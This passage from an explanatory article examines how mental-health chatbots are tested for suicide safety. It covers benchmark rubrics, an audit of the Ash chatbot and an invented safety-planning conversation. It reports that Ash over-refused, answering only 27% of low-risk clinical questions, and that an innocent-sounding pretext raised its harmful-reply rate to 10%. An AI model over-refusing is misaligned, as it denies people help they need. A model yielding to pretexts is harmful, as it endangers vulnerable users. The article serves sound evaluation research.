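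But the rubric doesn't require a plan. A chatbot could get the top rating in every category without asking Ruth about her warning signs, putting the steps in order or giving her anything to keep. Each conversation is rated separately, so a chatbot can't get credit for asking the next day whether the plan worked. The ratings cover only the text of the replies, so Claude's link to Koko's planning tool wouldn't count. A developer who aimed only for a high rating would improve detection and referral first, and might even avoid planning, because strategies that the user could find overwhelming lower the rating.

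These choices are reasonable for a test of safety, which is all Belli and colleagues claim to have made. They become a problem if companies or regulators treat a good result as proof that a chatbot helps.

*TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a broader test of how trustworthy models are in mental health, comes closer to rewarding planning. Its scoring guide for crises gives the highest rating to replies in which the chatbot asks whether the user has a crisis plan, follows up, checks for danger and gives local crisis lines. Asking Ruth whether she has a plan is a good start, but if she says no, the chatbot has to help her make one, and a test would need to score the plan itself. Donnelly's scale for how specific and personal each entry is would be a sensible place to begin.

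### What 20,000 real conversations showed

Simulated users can't show how real people write, so *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and the company has helped fund a fifth researcher's work.

Ash has two safeguards. Its conversational model is trained to give crisis resources, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and shows a banner when it detects risk. The researchers ran an AI judge over every conversation four times to find those where both safeguards failed. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge flagged and the classifier missed.

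| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The December figures are lower partly because clinicians read only the conversations that the judge had flagged in three of its four runs, rather than in just one.

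All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, Ash got the user to commit to contacting another person but didn't give a helpline. In another, the user said afterwards that the urge to self-harm had passed. The audit rightly counts both as failures to give crisis resources, but they show that this measure is a poor guide to whether a conversation helped.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. This overstates how reliable Ash has been shown to be, because 264 of the 800 were false alarms. In the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, the model failed to give resources three times, or nearly 4%.

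The researchers also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, in case the judge had missed some. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that fewer than 0.5% of all conversations are likely to be failures. But only about 1% of conversations involved any risk, so a 0.5% failure rate overall could mean that Ash failed half of the users who needed help. Six successes are too few to rule that out.

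The real conversations included things a test designer might not have thought of. One user had explained a private code in which symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and colours for how strong they were. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the model recognised it and gave crisis resources, as a clinician who knew the user might have done.

Ash also did well on prompts about suicide and self-harm from an existing test, giving harmful replies to 0.4% of them. The rate was between 8% and 44% for six general-purpose models tested without their apps' safeguards. Ash's rate rose to 10% when the researchers gave an innocent-sounding reason for asking. Its caution may also make it less helpful. On another test, it directly answered only 27% of questions that clinicians considered low-risk, while the GPT-5 models answered around 90%.

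The audit covers only users who agreed to share their data, and they may trust Ash more than other users do. It doesn't report how many of them made a safety plan, called a helpline or later attempted suicide.

### Ruth makes a plan with a chatbot

Suppose Ruth never went to the emergency department. At four the next afternoon, she tells a chatbot that last night was bad and she is dreading tonight. (This exchange is invented, and nobody has tested the replies.) The chatbot asks whether she is thinking of killing herself now. She says no, not since Denise rang. If she had said yes, or that she wasn't sure, the chatbot should have postponed the safety plan and helped her reach 988 or someone who could sit with her.

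The chatbot then asks what happened in the hours before things got bad. Ruth describes adding up her debts at the kitchen table, and the chatbot suggests that as a warning sign. She says that by then it's already too late, and that it starts when she takes the folder of bills out of the drawer after dinner. The chatbot asks her to write that down in her own words.

The chatbot suggests a breathing exercise as a way to cope alone, and Ruth writes "I suppose". A clinician would hear how flat that sounded, but the chatbot has only the two words, so it asks how likely she is, from 0 to 10, to do the exercise at one in the morning. She says two. When it asks what has ever held her attention on a bad night, she remembers a football podcast. She decides to listen to it in the living room and leave the folder in her locker at work.

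The chatbot then asks who she could tell if the podcast didn't help. Ruth names Denise but worries about being a nuisance. She and the chatbot write Denise a message: "Last night was worse than I let on. Could I ring you if it happens again?" The chatbot suggests sending it now, while Ruth feels able to, and she does.

Finally, the chatbot asks whether Ruth has thought of using anything at home to harm herself, and whether Denise could look after it for a while. The chatbot doesn't ask for details, and Ruth stops replying.

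| Part of the plan | Generic tip | What Ruth has now | What the chatbot may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Notice when your mood drops | Taking out the folder after dinner | Knowledge of Ruth beyond what she types |
| Coping alone | Try deep breathing | The podcast, with the folder in her locker | Memory of the plan when she next writes |
| People to ask for help | Reach out to someone you trust | A message that Denise has already received | A way to follow up if Denise doesn't answer |
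| Means safety | Make your home safe | Nothing yet | A way to act if Ruth is in danger |

A chatbot could give Ruth the whole list of generic tips in seconds, but she would still have to work out the details alone that night. The conversation required more questions than advice, and two of the chatbot's suggestions were wrong for her.

Some of the gaps in the last column are easier to fill than others. Ruth can save the plan outside the chat, so she can find it even if the chatbot no longer has it or the service is down. An app could message her the next morning to ask whether Denise replied. The chatbot's limited knowledge of Ruth is harder to fix, because it can't tell what she has left out. If she had named her brother, it would have needed to ask how he reacts to bad news and rely on her answer.

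Ruth's silence is the most serious problem. She may have gone to make tea, or the question may have upset her. A clinician in the same room could wait, ask again and stay with her. Unless she has named a trusted contact, most chatbots can only leave the crisis line's number on the screen, and she may not read it. A careful chatbot would therefore make sure she had that number, and had thought of someone who could be with her, before it asked about lethal means.

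When the plan is written also matters. *The Prevention of Suicide in Older Military Veterans*, a review, recommends that professionals write it with the patient in real time and not during an active crisis. *The Airman's Edge Project* instead treats the crisis response plan as something to use with people in acute distress. Both could be right if the plan is short enough and someone is there to help. Ruth is more likely to message a chatbot at two in the morning than at four in the afternoon. At that hour it could help her with one step, such as ringing Denise, and leave the rest of the plan until the next day, but that would work only if she came back or the app reminded her.
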